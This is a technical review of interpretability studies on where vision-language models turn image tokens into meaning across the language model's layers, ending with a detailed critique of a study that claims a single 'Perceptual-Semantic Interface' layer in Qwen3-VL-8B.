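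## The view that meaning forms across the middle layers of the language model

On this view, image tokens enter the language model carrying mainly information about appearance, and the middle layers turn them into representations that match those of text. In the photograph of the dog on the sofa, the dog's patches would mainly encode "brown" and "curly" in the first few layers of LLaVA-1.5. They would begin to encode "dog" around layer 10, in much the same form as if the user had typed a caption, and the later layers would use it to produce an answer.

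The main causal evidence comes from Palacios and colleagues, who measured in 2026 how much accuracy VLMs lose when image tokens bypass some layers. Several earlier studies, using different methods, had pointed to the middle of the network, though not always to the same layers.

### Image tokens that drift towards words

The drift towards words that Neo and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5 with the logit lens is modest. For each of 170 photographs with a large object, they chose the layer where the most object patches decoded to the object's name. Even at that layer, an average of only 23.7% of the object patches decoded to the name. In another VLM, Qwen2-VL-2B, the average was 6.5% over 253 photographs, and the chosen layer was on average 25.1 of 29.

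The scoring was strict, since only the object's own name counted. But the best layers were at relative depths of about 0.78 and 0.87, which is later than the middle of the network, where this view says meaning forms. Some patches in Qwen2-VL also gave the right name in the earliest layers. Neo and colleagues suggest this may be because its connector does more of the processing than LLaVA's.

Their token ablations test where in the picture the information is stored, not at which layer it becomes meaning. Replacing only the tokens on the object, about 13 of them, removed the object from 33% of the descriptions that had named it. Replacing the neighbouring tokens as well raised this to 72%. Replacing the 40 tokens that a gradient-based method ranked as most important removed the object from 49%. Replacing the "register tokens", a few background tokens with unusually long vectors that may store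 information about the whole picture, removed it from only 5%.

Information about an object therefore sits mostly at and around its own patches. But the ablation used an average vector at the language model's input, which erases both visual details such as brown fur and the concept "dog", so the result fits any view of the boundary. The LLaVA sample also seems small, at about 40 pictures, because the published percentages all match whole numbers of pictures out of 39 or 41. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern, with 83% for the object's patches and their neighbours and 9% for 40 random tokens.

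Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024), in *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, divided the path through the language model into four phases. At each layer of LLaVA-1.5 and another VLM, InstructBLIP, they compared every image token v with every token w of the instruction:

s(l) = (1/mn) Σ Σ cos(v(i, l), w(j, l)), summing over m image tokens and n text tokens

The average rose in the first layers, dipped between about layers 3 and 10, climbed through most of the remaining layers and fell at the end. They interpret the rise as an initial alignment of image and text, the dip as separate processing of the two, the climb as fusion and the final fall as preparation of the output. A logit-lens test showed a similar pattern in the later phases. The share of caption words that appeared among the image tokens' top words rose from 0.1 to 0.39 between layers 10 and 32, then declined.

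The similarity curve is weak evidence about meaning. The instruction was the same for every picture and did not describe any of them, so a rise can't show that the image patches of a dog are moving closer to the word "dog". Vectors inside a transformer also often share a common direction, which raises every cosine similarity. The instruction's tokens take in image information from the layers below, so the similarity could rise because the text vectors change while the image vectors stay mostly the same.

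### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, corrected for the common direction by subtracting a baseline. They borrowed their idea from a theory in neuroscience, according to which separate brain regions for sight, hearing and so on feed a central hub that stores meaning. Their hypothesis is that a language model places inputs with the same meaning near one another, whatever form the inputs take. For a picture, this predicts that

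sim(picture, its own caption) > sim(picture, another picture's caption)

Tests on text supported the idea. Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, representations of translations were more similar than those of mismatched sentences, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. When Llama-3, a language model trained mostly on English, processed Chinese text, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word from about layer 17 until layer 31. Wu and colleagues then tested two VLMs, LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, on 1,000 captioned photographs and again found that matching images and captions were more similar than mismatched ones.

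This measure is relative. A picture's vector can be closer to its own caption's vector than to another caption's and still be far from both. The result is therefore consistent with a shared space, but it does not show that pictures and text fully merge in it.

In their patch-level test of LLaVA on plain red, green, blue and black images, the colour's name was the top word at more than 20% of patches in some intermediate layers. Colour is perceptual information, so these layers put appearance as well as meaning into a word-like form. The "semantic" hub may therefore represent anything that language can name.

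Wu and colleagues also gave Chameleon an image with two colours and overwrote the vectors of one colour's patches with a vector built from the output embeddings of two words, the new colour minus the old. The model then had to name both colours, which helps rule out that it merely repeated the inserted word, since it could then get the untouched colour wrong. They report that such edits reliably produced the intended answers. The test had only 48 cases, and each edit applied to the chosen layer and every layer after it. It shows that a direction derived from word embeddings can work as a colour at an image position, but it does not show at which layer this begins to matter.

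### The order in which image information reaches the question

If meaning forms in the middle layers, the text should draw on the image there. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced this with attention knockout, mainly in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, whose language model has 40 layers. They used six types of question, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", and kept only those the model answered correctly, an average of 920 per type. They blocked attention in windows of nine layers and recorded the relative change in the probability p of the correct word:

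change = (p after − p before) / p before × 100%

Blocking attention from the question to the image at layers 0 to 4 lowered the probability by about 60% on average. Blocking it around layer 10 lowered the probability by about 21% on average for four of the six question types and by less for the other two.

They then separated the patches covering the objects in the question from the rest. The other patches accounted for most of the early drop, and the object patches for most of the later one. This suggests that the question's positions first take in information about the whole scene, then about the relevant objects. In the middle layers, the information passes from the question to the last position, and blocking that link lowered the probability by up to 30%. The direct link from the image to the last position mattered little for most question types.

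Neo and colleagues found a somewhat larger direct link. They tested 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" Blocking attention from the last position to the object and its neighbours at layers 15 to 24 left 82% of the answers correct, and blocking it at every layer left 67% correct. The two studies used different questions, and Neo and colleagues also began the model's answer with "It is a", so the model only had to supply a noun at the last position.

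Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last position and found that the answer appeared in lower case about halfway through the network. Its probability rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the type of question. In later layers the capitalised form replaced it, as when "right" became "Right". This supports the view that the model settles the content of an answer and its form in separate stages. The 60% drop at layers 0 to 4 is harder to reconcile with the middle-layer view, because it implies that the model starts using image information at the text positions almost immediately.

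### Skipping layers in seven models

Palacios and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the early layers. They studied seven VLMs and reported detailed results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B (OneVision) and InternVL2 8B. They scaled the scores on six benchmarks of 2,000 questions each so that the intact model scores 1 and the model with the image removed from every layer scores 0.

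One experiment skipped image processing in the first layer, then the first two, and so on. With the first six layers skipped, all three models kept more than 90% of their performance. With around half the layers skipped, they did no better than without the image. Another experiment skipped a window of five layers and moved the window along the network. Windows near the beginning or end did little harm, and the most damaging ones lay between relative depths of 0.25 and 0.44.

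| Model | Layers in the language model | Most damaging window (approximate centre) | Same-class clustering peaks at | Picture and caption prompts match best at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32 | 8 | 12 | 6–13 |
| OneVision 4B | 36 | 16 | 20 | 16–22 |
| InternVL2 8B | 32 | 12 | 16 | 8–13 |

The finding that early skipping is harmless seems to contradict the early drop that Zhang and colleagues found. The skipping experiment intervenes more broadly, since it cuts every text position off from the image, not only the question, and also stops processing the image tokens. The most likely explanation is that the studies measure damage differently. If the correct word's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.36, a relative drop of 60%, and the next most likely word is at 0.30, the answer stays the same and accuracy does not fall.

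Model size may also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that, in its early layers, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 took in less information from patches outside the relevant objects than the larger version did. The early transfer therefore probably exists but is rarely essential, because later layers can supply most of the information the text did not receive earlier.

### Categories at the last position of the prompt

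For the clustering column in the table, Palacios and colleagues used a measure called label overlap. They gave the models pictures from seven classification datasets, with ten classes each, and asked multiple-choice questions about them. At each layer, they took the vector at the last position of the prompt, found its k = 30 nearest neighbours and counted how many came from the same class:

label overlap = (1/nk) Σ (number of the k neighbours of picture i that share its class), summing over n pictures

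With ten classes of equal size, unrelated vectors would have an overlap of about 0.1. The measured overlap rose to a peak of about 0.9. The researchers also shuffled the answer letters, so "dog" might be option A for one picture and option D for the next. Vectors that cluster by class at the peak must therefore encode the category, not the letter. In later layers, the overlap fell below 0.4 as the vectors regrouped by the letter of the correct answer.

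This is good evidence that the category is available at the last position in the network's middle layers, and that later layers convert it into the required format. One of the seven datasets contains textures rather than objects, so a small part of the average reflects perceptual information.

The rising part of the curve is much weaker evidence about the boundary. At layer 0, the vector at the last position is the same for every picture, because it represents only the prompt's final piece of text. Label overlap must therefore start near chance and can rise only as attention brings in information from other positions, even if every image token already carried "dog" when it entered the language model. The linear probe and the logit lens in the same study also read the last position, so all three measurements show when the category arrives there, not when it first exists in the image tokens.

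In all three models, the peak comes about four layers after the centre of the most damaging window. This fits the interpretation that image information first moves into the text tokens, and category information then builds up at the last position.

### Information imbalance between pictures and captions

The table's final column comes from a comparison of pictures with text. Palacios and colleagues gave each model a question with a picture, then the same question with a caption in place of the picture. They took the last-position vectors from both prompts and asked whether items that are neighbours in one set are also neighbours in the other. Their measure is the information imbalance:

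Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) Σ r(i), summing over N items

Here r(i) is the rank of item i's nearest neighbour in set A when all the other items are ordered by their distance from i in set B. A rank of 1 means that the neighbour is also the nearest in B. The overall measure is about 1 for unrelated sets and, when N is large, close to 0 for sets with the same neighbours.

This toy example uses invented positions on a line. In the picture set, dog is at 0, cat at 1, car at 5 and bus at 7. In the caption set, dog is at 0, cat at 2, car at 3 and bus at 10.

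| Item | Nearest in pictures | Its rank in captions | Nearest in captions | Its rank in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat | 1 | cat | 1 |
| Cat | dog | 2 | car | 2 |
| Car | bus | 3 | cat | 2 |
| Bus | car | 1 | car | 1 |
| Sum | | 7 | | 6 |

With N = 4, the factor 2/N² is 1/8, so

Δ(pictures → captions) = 7/8 = 0.875

Δ(captions → pictures) = 6/8 = 0.75

The captions predict which pictures are neighbours slightly better than the pictures predict which captions are neighbours. The researchers chose this measure because it can show this difference, whereas cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Because every rank is at least 1, the lowest possible score is 0.5 with four items and below 0.001 with 3,000.

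In the real models, both values dropped sharply in the middle layers after visual instruction tuning, the stage that trains the language model itself on questions about images. From about layer 17 to layer 27 of OneVision, captions predicted pictures better than pictures predicted captions, so the text prompts still carried information that the picture prompts lacked.

The two prompts contain the same question, so some of the match must come from the question rather than the picture. Comparing the models before and after tuning helps separate the two effects, because the match improved even though the question was present both times.

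In an appendix to the study, the researchers applied the measure to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 7B, and the result looks different. They compared the average of the last 173 of the 576 image tokens with the average of the caption's tokens. The values below are means of the two directions and use caption vectors from layers 6 to 17.

| Image tokens from layers | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
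|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 6–17 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 18–32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Tuning improved the match between image tokens and text most in the middle layers, as the view predicts. But the match was closest in the late layers, where it was already close before the language model had trained on any images. Even in the first five layers, the value is far below 1, which is what unrelated vectors would give. The match at the image tokens therefore starts early and becomes closer with depth, while the peak in the middle layers occurs at the last position of the prompt.

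### Training only the middle layers

If the language model joins images to text mainly in its middle layers, training only those layers should be nearly enough. Palacios and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning of two models, updating only layers 6 to 16 of the language model in LLaVA-1.5 7B and layers 8 to 25 in OneVision 4B. For comparison, they also tuned each model by updating only the remaining layers. They trained the connector in every case, along with OneVision's vision encoder. The scores are percentages of each model's score when all its layers are trained.

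| Tasks | LLaVA, layers 6–16 | LLaVA, other layers | OneVision, layers 8–25 | OneVision, other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about images | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions about images | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Choosing the correct caption | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All image tasks | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
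| Text-only tasks | 99.4 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.1 |

In LLaVA, training 11 layers worked better than training the other 21. In OneVision, where each group has 18 layers, the middle group did better overall but slightly worse on both caption tasks. Training windows of eight layers at various depths worked best in the early-to-middle part of both networks.

The advantage should be larger on tasks that depend more on the picture. To check this, they defined a benchmark's image reliance as

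(score with image − score without image) / score with image

InternVL2, for instance, scores 81.7 with images and 21.0 without them on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, which gives a reliance of 0.74. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it scores 97.1 with images and 74.4 without them, which gives a reliance of 0.23. The researchers averaged reliance over four VLMs. Across 18 benchmarks, this average had a moderate rank correlation of about 0.5 with the advantage of the middle layers.

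Training only the outer layers also made LLaVA worse at plain text. Its score on one common-sense test fell from 60.5 to 41.9, as the last row of the table shows. Part of its 5-point deficit on image tasks may therefore reflect general harm to the language model. OneVision shows no such harm, so its smaller gap of 2.4 points is a better estimate of what the middle layers contribute.

This experiment shows where changes to the weights are most useful. Even if image tokens carried meaning from the start, the middle layers could still be the best layers to train, because that is where text tokens take in information from the image.

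### Text features that fit image tokens late

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, examined the image tokens directly. They joined CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model, with a single trained matrix and left both networks unchanged. This let them use sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma's text vectors. If an image token is made of the same features as text, such an autoencoder should reconstruct it well from a few features. At each layer, they measured the average squared error over the N image tokens:

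E(l) = (1/N) Σ ‖v(i, l) − SAE(v(i, l))‖²

Venhoff and colleagues also counted the active features and, for 1,000 examples, asked GPT-4o whether any of the three strongest features had a description that strongly matched something in the picture. All three measurements converged around layer 18 of 26, a relative depth of 0.69. They conclude that image tokens are misaligned with the early layers and align with the language model's own features only in the middle-to-late layers.

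An image token with a high error may still have meaning. Image vectors in such VLMs are often at least ten times as long as text vectors, and if the autoencoder misses the same proportion of a vector ten times as long, the squared error is a hundred times as large. The feature descriptions are better evidence because they concern content. The model was also weak. It scored 39.6% on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, which is about what LLaVA-1.5 7B scored without any picture when Palacios and colleagues tested it (39.1%). It did better on questions about whether an object is present, answering 72.6% correctly.

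The late convergence does not occur in every language model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same training procedure with more language models. Image tokens came to fit the text features in later layers of Gemma, but not in those of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Image tokens can therefore carry usable meaning without fitting a text autoencoder.

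Kravets and colleagues then added the autoencoder's error to the connector's training loss:

total loss = error in predicting the answer + reconstruction error of the image tokens

With this change, image tokens matched the text features immediately in every language model the researchers tested, and the strongest features described something in the picture about three times as often. The smallest Gemma model lost a little accuracy on most benchmarks, while LLaMA improved on most of them. The matching features also affected the output. By adding or subtracting a text feature at chosen image tokens, the researchers could replace or remove an object in the model's description more successfully than the best methods that edit the vision encoder.

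Late alignment therefore results from how developers usually train connectors, and the architecture does not require it. The experiment does not show how early meaning appears in the image tokens of ordinary VLMs, which train without the extra loss.

### Not yet formed, or already there

The first six layers may be unnecessary for images either because meaning has not yet begun to form there or because the image tokens already carry their meaning when they enter the model, leaving those layers nothing to add. Label overlap, the matching of last-position vectors and the training experiment fit both explanations.

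The skipping results for LLaVA-1.5 don't distinguish between them either. Skipping could do damage by halting the processing of the image tokens or by cutting the text off from them, whereas knockout only cuts the text off. Palacios and colleagues ran both and found that they do damage at the same depths in LLaVA, so the accuracy it loses when image tokens bypass layers may come largely from the cut links. Copying the image vectors forward while still letting the text attend to them would isolate the effect of processing, but the study does not include that test.

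When the researchers skipped just a few early layers for text-only prompts, by contrast, performance fell almost to chance. Early layers assemble pieces of words into words and phrases, a step that image tokens seem not to need. Palacios and colleagues regard this difference between text and image tokens as consistent with the Mid-Layer Leap, the finding that image tokens entering the language model most resemble text from its middle layers. The difference would also be consistent with image tokens still carrying only information about appearance, since layers trained to assemble words might do nothing useful with them.

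Llama-3.2-Vision-90B is a more informative comparison because its language model has no image tokens. Instead, cross-attention layers placed at intervals let the text draw directly on the vision encoder's output, which the language model never processes. Palacios and colleagues switched off some of these cross-attention layers and measured the effect on performance. With only those between layers 10 and 65 active, the model scored 103.5% of the intact model's performance. With only the others active, it scored 39.5%. The text therefore depends on the middle layers for image information even though no image tokens are developing there, so heavy transfer in the middle of a network does not show that the image acquires its meaning at that depth. However, the cross-attention layers have their own trained weights, which may do some of the conversion from visual features to meaning.

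The best evidence that the language model adds something to the image tokens comes from OneVision. Blocking the text's attention to the image between layers 6 and 12 had no effect, but skipping those layers greatly reduced performance. The layers therefore change the image tokens in a way that the text needs later, so the tokens were not complete when they entered the language model. The benchmarks mix questions about objects, positions, counts and relations, so the result doesn't show whether these layers supply the category "dog", work out that the dog is on the sofa, or put existing information into a form that later layers can use.

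## The view that one layer is the interface and holds the reasoning circuits

On this view, a single layer turns appearance into meaning and also contains the circuits that reason about the picture. In the photograph of the dog on the sofa, the early layers would hold mostly "brown", "curly" and "red". One layer would turn these into concepts such as "dog" and "lying on", which the model can count, compare and combine. Later layers would put the result into words.

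The case for this view comes from a single study of Qwen3-VL-8B from March 2026. The author proposes a "Perceptual-Semantic Interface" at layer 21 of the language model's 36 layers (a relative depth of 0.58) and reports "visual thought circuits" there, which are small sets of SAE features that affect the model's answers. The author claims that these circuits are stable, meaning they respond predictably to intervention, whereas edits at an earlier layer cause chaos.

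The claim is unusually precise, so it is easy to check. Much of the evidence for it does not hold up, mostly for reasons visible in the study's own formulas and tables.

### Seven types of question about coloured shapes

The author generated 9,000 questions about simple drawn scenes and set aside 1,500 of them for testing. Each scene is 128 by 128 pixels, divided into a 4 by 4 grid with at most one object per cell. Each object has one of 15 shapes, 12 colours and two sizes. Because a program draws the scenes, it can also compute the correct answers. A second program recomputed all 9,000 answers and found no errors.

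Every question belongs to one of seven types:

| Type | What the question asks | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | how many objects fit a description | "How many…" |
| Comparison | which of two groups is larger | "Are there more… than…" |
| Spatial | where one object is relative to another | "…to the left of…" |
| Pattern | which colour completes a 3 by 3 panel of tiles | "To complete the pattern…" |
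| Existence | whether an object is present | "Is there an…" |
| Global | a property of the whole scene | "Are all objects…" |
| Attribute logic | a condition with "not" or "or" | "…that are not…" |

The author averaged the vectors at all positions of a layer into one vector per question, then trained a linear probe to predict the question's type from that vector. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

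| Layers | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 34.05% |
| 6–11 | 58.60% |
| 12–17 | 85.40% |
| 21 | 99.37% |
| 22–23 | 98.80% |
| 24–35 | 96.50% |

Layer 21 has the highest score, so the author looked for circuits there.

### From a feature to an edit

The next step was to train an SAE on vectors from layer 21. It has a dictionary of 32,768 features and keeps only the 32 most active ones for any vector, setting the others to zero. To find the features that go with a type of question, the author used Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two averages are:

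d = (mean activation on this type − mean activation on the other types) / pooled standard deviation

For instance, a feature belongs to the "pattern" set if d is at least 1.5 for pattern questions. A "global" set was built in the same way, and most of the experiments used these two sets.

To edit the model, the author rescales the features of a set by a factor λ:

h′ = h + Σ (λ − 1) z f, summing over the features in the set

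Here h is the vector in the residual stream, z is how active a feature is, and f is its direction. If a feature's activation is 3, a scale of 2 adds another 3f to the vector. A scale of 0 subtracts 3f, which removes the feature, and a scale of 0.5 removes half of it. A scale of 1 leaves the vector unchanged.

At layer 21, doubling the pattern set raised accuracy by between 0.37 and 1.03 percentage points in the main tests. Removing the set changed 57% of the answers, although it makes up less than 0.5% of the dictionary. Removing the pattern and global sets together changed 77%. But editing the union of the two sets at a scale of 0.5 lowered accuracy. The study's main conclusion is that feature sets that work on their own interfere with each other when combined.

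By contrast, edits at layer 10 typically lowered accuracy by about 16 points. The author took this as a sign that the model had not yet reached the boundary by that layer.

To explain the contrast, the author proposes a three-stage hypothesis. In the early layers, fine-grained perceptual signals dominate, so no clear direction represents a concept and any edit acts as noise. At layer 21, image tokens arrive in a space organised by meaning, where concepts are easiest to separate and edits work cleanly. After about layer 24, the vectors bend towards output words, so a straight-line edit misses its target. The author likens layer 21 to a silent chain of thought. The experiments do not measure this bending, which the author leaves to future work. The author also accepts that the transition may lie at a different depth in other models.

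### A probe for the question, not the picture

The probe's labels are types of question, which is a problem for any claim about perception. The same scene of two navy triangles and a red circle could be paired with a counting, existence or spatial question, and the label would change while the objects, categories and relations in the picture stayed the same. A probe could therefore predict the label perfectly without having learned anything about what is in the picture.

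The probe could learn a lot about a question's type from its words. "How many" marks a counting question, and "to complete the pattern" marks a pattern question. A few types have similar openings, but a person who had never seen the pictures could still sort nearly all the questions correctly. The probe has access to this information because the pooled vector includes the positions of the question's words.

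The image positions can hold almost none of the reasoning, because the study's prompts place the picture before the question, so image tokens cannot draw on the question's words. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, found that image tokens do carry information about the question when it comes first in two other VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They trained probes on the image tokens of coloured shapes to predict whether a question was about that shape. Accuracy rose from chance in the early layers to a peak in the middle-to-late ones. When they replaced the question with an empty prompt or a plain description, accuracy stayed at chance at every layer.

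In the layer-21 study, the picture reveals the question type only for pattern questions, and only through its appearance, because those scenes contain a panel of coloured tiles. The study's best example of a "semantic" feature, feature 2398 from the pattern set, has the same weakness. It is active on the coloured tiles and not on the background, so it may detect patterns as a concept or just panels of coloured tiles.

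The author ran a control with shuffled labels, on which the probe scored 14.31%, almost exactly chance. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) explains that this control checks whether a probe uses information in the vectors rather than simply learning the task from its training data. The control can't show whether that information came from the picture or the question, since shuffling the labels breaks their link with both.

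A better control is to train a second probe on the question without a picture. Xu and colleagues did this when they probed VLMs for visual judgements, such as number. On three of their tasks, the question-only probe stayed near chance, while the probe given the picture did better through most layers. On the seven question types, a question-only probe would probably do very well. Another solution is to keep the wording fixed. In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025), researchers train a probe to recognise things like dog breeds while the question stays the same, then reword the question to see which layers are sensitive to the change.

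Pooling could explain why the probe scores only 34% in the first layers, even if the wording gives the type away. A question of a dozen or so words contributes only a small share of an average that also covers all the image tokens. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026), a study of VLMs that read documents, found that probes on text tokens alone often did better in early layers than probes on other tokens, and attributed this to information from the question. Accuracy on the pooled vectors may therefore rise as the model builds a stronger summary of the question, regardless of how it processes the image.

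Earlier work found such a summary at a similar depth. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) gave VLMs examples of a task, such as matching countries with their capitals, as either text or images, and decoded the vector at the last position of the prompt at every layer. With both text and images, the vector decoded to the punctuation mark at that position for roughly the first half of the layers, to a summary of the task for the next 40%, and to the answer for the last 10%. In a model with 36 layers, the task phase would run from about layer 18 to layer 32, which includes layer 21. The match proves little because the prompts and models were different, but a task summary could explain the layer-21 peak without a boundary between perception and meaning.

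The peak is also less sharp than a phase transition should be. Average accuracy climbs almost steadily, by about 25 points from the first block of six layers to the second and about 27 from the second to the third. Layers 22 and 23 score only 0.57 points below layer 21, which is about nine questions if the probe was scored on the full test set, and there are no separate figures for layers 18 to 20. According to the text, accuracy stays below 40% up to layer 11, but the table lists 58.6% for layers 6 to 11. The table's figure is four times chance, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's label of "perceptual noise" for those layers.

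### The layer where an edit of zero does damage

The contrast between layers 10 and 21 is the study's main evidence that something changes in between. The author examined it by trying 15 scales at layer 10. The table below lists five of them with the edit each should produce, as a multiple of z f. It also gives the edit under a second reading, because the study sometimes describes its edits as adding a vector of fixed size.

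| Scale | Edit under the formula | Edit if the scale is additive | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −25.5 | 48.1% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −16.6 | 34.5% |
| 1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | −16.0 | 33.1% |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −17.8 | 38.2% |
| 2.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −4.7 | 27.2% |

A third of the model's answers change and accuracy falls by 16 points at a scale of 1, even though, under the formula, that scale should change nothing. Something other than the stated edit must be causing these changes.

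The additive reading doesn't work either. Adding a smaller vector should keep the model closer to its normal behaviour, and at zero the damage has to vanish. But the damage is greatest at 0.2, the smallest scale tested. The author explains this by saying that weak edits act as adversarial noise and strong ones overpower it. That would require the loss to shrink from 25.5 points to zero between 0.2 and 0, and the study doesn't report any scale in that range.

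A more ordinary explanation is reconstruction error. An SAE never reproduces a vector perfectly. If the software replaces the original vector with the SAE's version of it and then rescales the chosen features, the real edit is

h′ = h − e + Σ (λ − 1) z f

where e is the part of h that the SAE fails to reproduce. With a scale of 1, the last term disappears but the error stays.

At layer 10 that error could be very large. The author trained the SAE on layer 21 and reports using it for all later analyses and interventions. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that researchers must train SAEs separately for each model and layer. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) found that neighbouring layers of small language models can share one, but it also cites evidence that reconstruction gets worse as the layers get further apart. A single SAE is therefore unlikely to work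 well across a gap of 11 layers. The survey adds that an SAE can considerably harm a model's performance even on the layer it was trained on. In one experiment it cites, running a model on reconstructed vectors reduced performance as much as cutting its training compute to a tenth.

Reconstruction error would explain why accuracy hardly varies between scales of 0.45 and 1.5, where it drops by 15.7 to 17.8 points. The error is the same at every scale in that range, and the rescaled features contribute little. Reconstruction error doesn't obviously explain why the model recovers at a scale of 2. Perhaps the doubled features happen to make up for some of what the reconstruction left out, but that is a guess.

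The same explanation would account for a result at layer 21, where the author edited random sets of features "of equivalent sparsity" as a control and about 15% of the answers changed. Only 32 of 32,768 features are active at a time, so a handful chosen at random would nearly always be inactive, and under the formula, rescaling an inactive feature has no effect. Unless the author picked random features that were as active as the real ones, a background disturbance must have changed those answers. In the comparable test, doubling the pattern set changed about 11% of the answers and the union edit about 15%, so the same disturbance may have caused most of those changes too.

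Too little training data may have made the reconstruction worse. The author writes that the SAE learned from pooled signals. If each of the 6,000 training questions supplied one pooled vector, the SAE had more than five times as many features as training examples, and each feature was active about six times on average. By comparison, Ghilardi and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on a billion tokens. If the author instead used every position separately, there would be many more vectors, but they would all still come from drawings of coloured shapes.

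### Two sets of features, each turned down by half

The paper presents the union result as the effect of activating two sets of features at once, but under the formula a scale of 0.5 halves them. The pattern set was doubled when tested alone, so the comparison is between strengthening one set and weakening two. Since removing both sets changes 77% of the answers, weakening both would likely reduce accuracy more than strengthening one. A fair test would double each set alone, then double both.

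The author's explanation of the interference starts from a measurement. The average edits for the two sets point partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.33. According to the study, they therefore cancel out, the combined signal shrinks towards zero, and the model's normalisation step amplifies the noise that remains. The length of the sum of two vectors u and v follows from

‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2 ‖u‖ ‖v‖ cos θ

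Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of −0.33 have a sum of length √1.34, or about 1.16, which is longer than either vector alone. Whatever their lengths, the sum can't be shorter than 94% of the longer vector. These are averages, and individual questions could differ, but a cosine of −0.33 is far from cancellation. If two edits did cancel completely, the model would behave normally because there would be no net edit.

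The author reports that matching the length of the union edit to that of a single-set edit did not restore accuracy. This counts against the idea that the union edit was merely too large. But it doesn't rule out that scaling the features down caused the harm, because halving two useful feature sets can do harm whatever the edit's length.

Two sets of features may still interfere for other reasons. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), researchers have not settled whether SAEs faithfully recover how a model combines features or introduce combinations that the model does not have. An SAE trained on a narrow set of drawings seems poorly suited to settling this question.

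### Small gains and uneven controls

Doubling the pattern set helps only slightly. The average gain ranges from 0.63 to 1.55 points on random subsets of the synthetic questions, and it is 0.22 points on all 1,500 test questions. In that full run, the edit changed about 157 answers, for a net gain of about three correct ones.

The control with random features lowered accuracy by 0.77 ± 1.0 points, while the comparable run with the real pattern features raised it by 1.03 ± 0.7 points. The gap of 1.8 points somewhat supports the author's view, but each result is about as large as its spread. The evidence for the union is weaker. The union edit lowered accuracy by 0.62 points on subsets of 1,000 questions, and the random control lowered it by 0.67 points on subsets of 600. The two edits also changed almost the same share of answers.

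To see whether the effects carry over, the author applied the same SAE and feature sets to four existing benchmarks. NLVR2 has statements about pairs of photographs, VSR has statements about how objects in a photograph relate, the task in SNLI-VE is to judge whether a picture supports a sentence, and CLEVR has questions about rendered shapes.

| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Pattern set at scale 2 (points) | Union at scale 0.5 (points) |
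|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenes | 70.6% | +0.22 | −2.33 |
| NLVR2 | 89.5% | +2.54 | −6.29 |
| VSR | 82.8% | +1.37 | −4.53 |
| SNLI-VE | 40.7% | −0.33 | −3.18 |
| CLEVR | 53.2% | +1.53 | −2.68 |

The union edit lowers accuracy on all five benchmarks, which is the most consistent result in the study. This shows that the edit does harm, but not that combining the sets causes it. The pattern column is harder to interpret. The features came from questions about coloured tiles, yet among the four benchmarks with a gain, they help least on the synthetic scenes, which include those questions, and most on photographs that contain no such panels. The gain on the photographs is therefore unlikely to come from better reasoning about patterns. The SNLI-VE figure also suggests a fault in the set-up. The author converted the benchmark to a choice between two answers, so random guessing would score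 about 50%, but Qwen3-VL-8B scores 40.7%.

The author describes the findings as replicated across several VLM families, but in InternVL3.5 the effect is reversed. A circuit might still be real in both models if amplifying it helps one and hurts the other, but this is not the predictable response the author set out to find.

Song and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they predicted a particular answer before each edit. They computed the average difference between an object's image tokens when the question was about that object and when it was not. They predicted that adding this vector to a shape that wasn't green would make the model count it as green and answer "two" instead of "one". Across their three tasks, success rates ranged from about 60% for counting to nearly 100%, well above those for random vectors of the same length. Their edits covered blocks of 15 layers in the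 middle and later parts of the network, so the result does not favour a single layer. The layer-21 study mostly measures how many answers change and whether accuracy goes up, and neither measure can show that an edit had the effect its label describes.

An edit may improve a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the picture. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to read one object's position relative to another. The probe for "above" and "below" reached 94% accuracy, although the model answered only 59% of these questions correctly. Strengthening the relevant direction raised the model's accuracy to 79%. When they replaced every picture with a plain grey one, the model's accuracy without the edit barely changed, and the edit still added 19 points. The edit had strengthened a bias towards answering "above" rather than recovering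 hidden visual knowledge.

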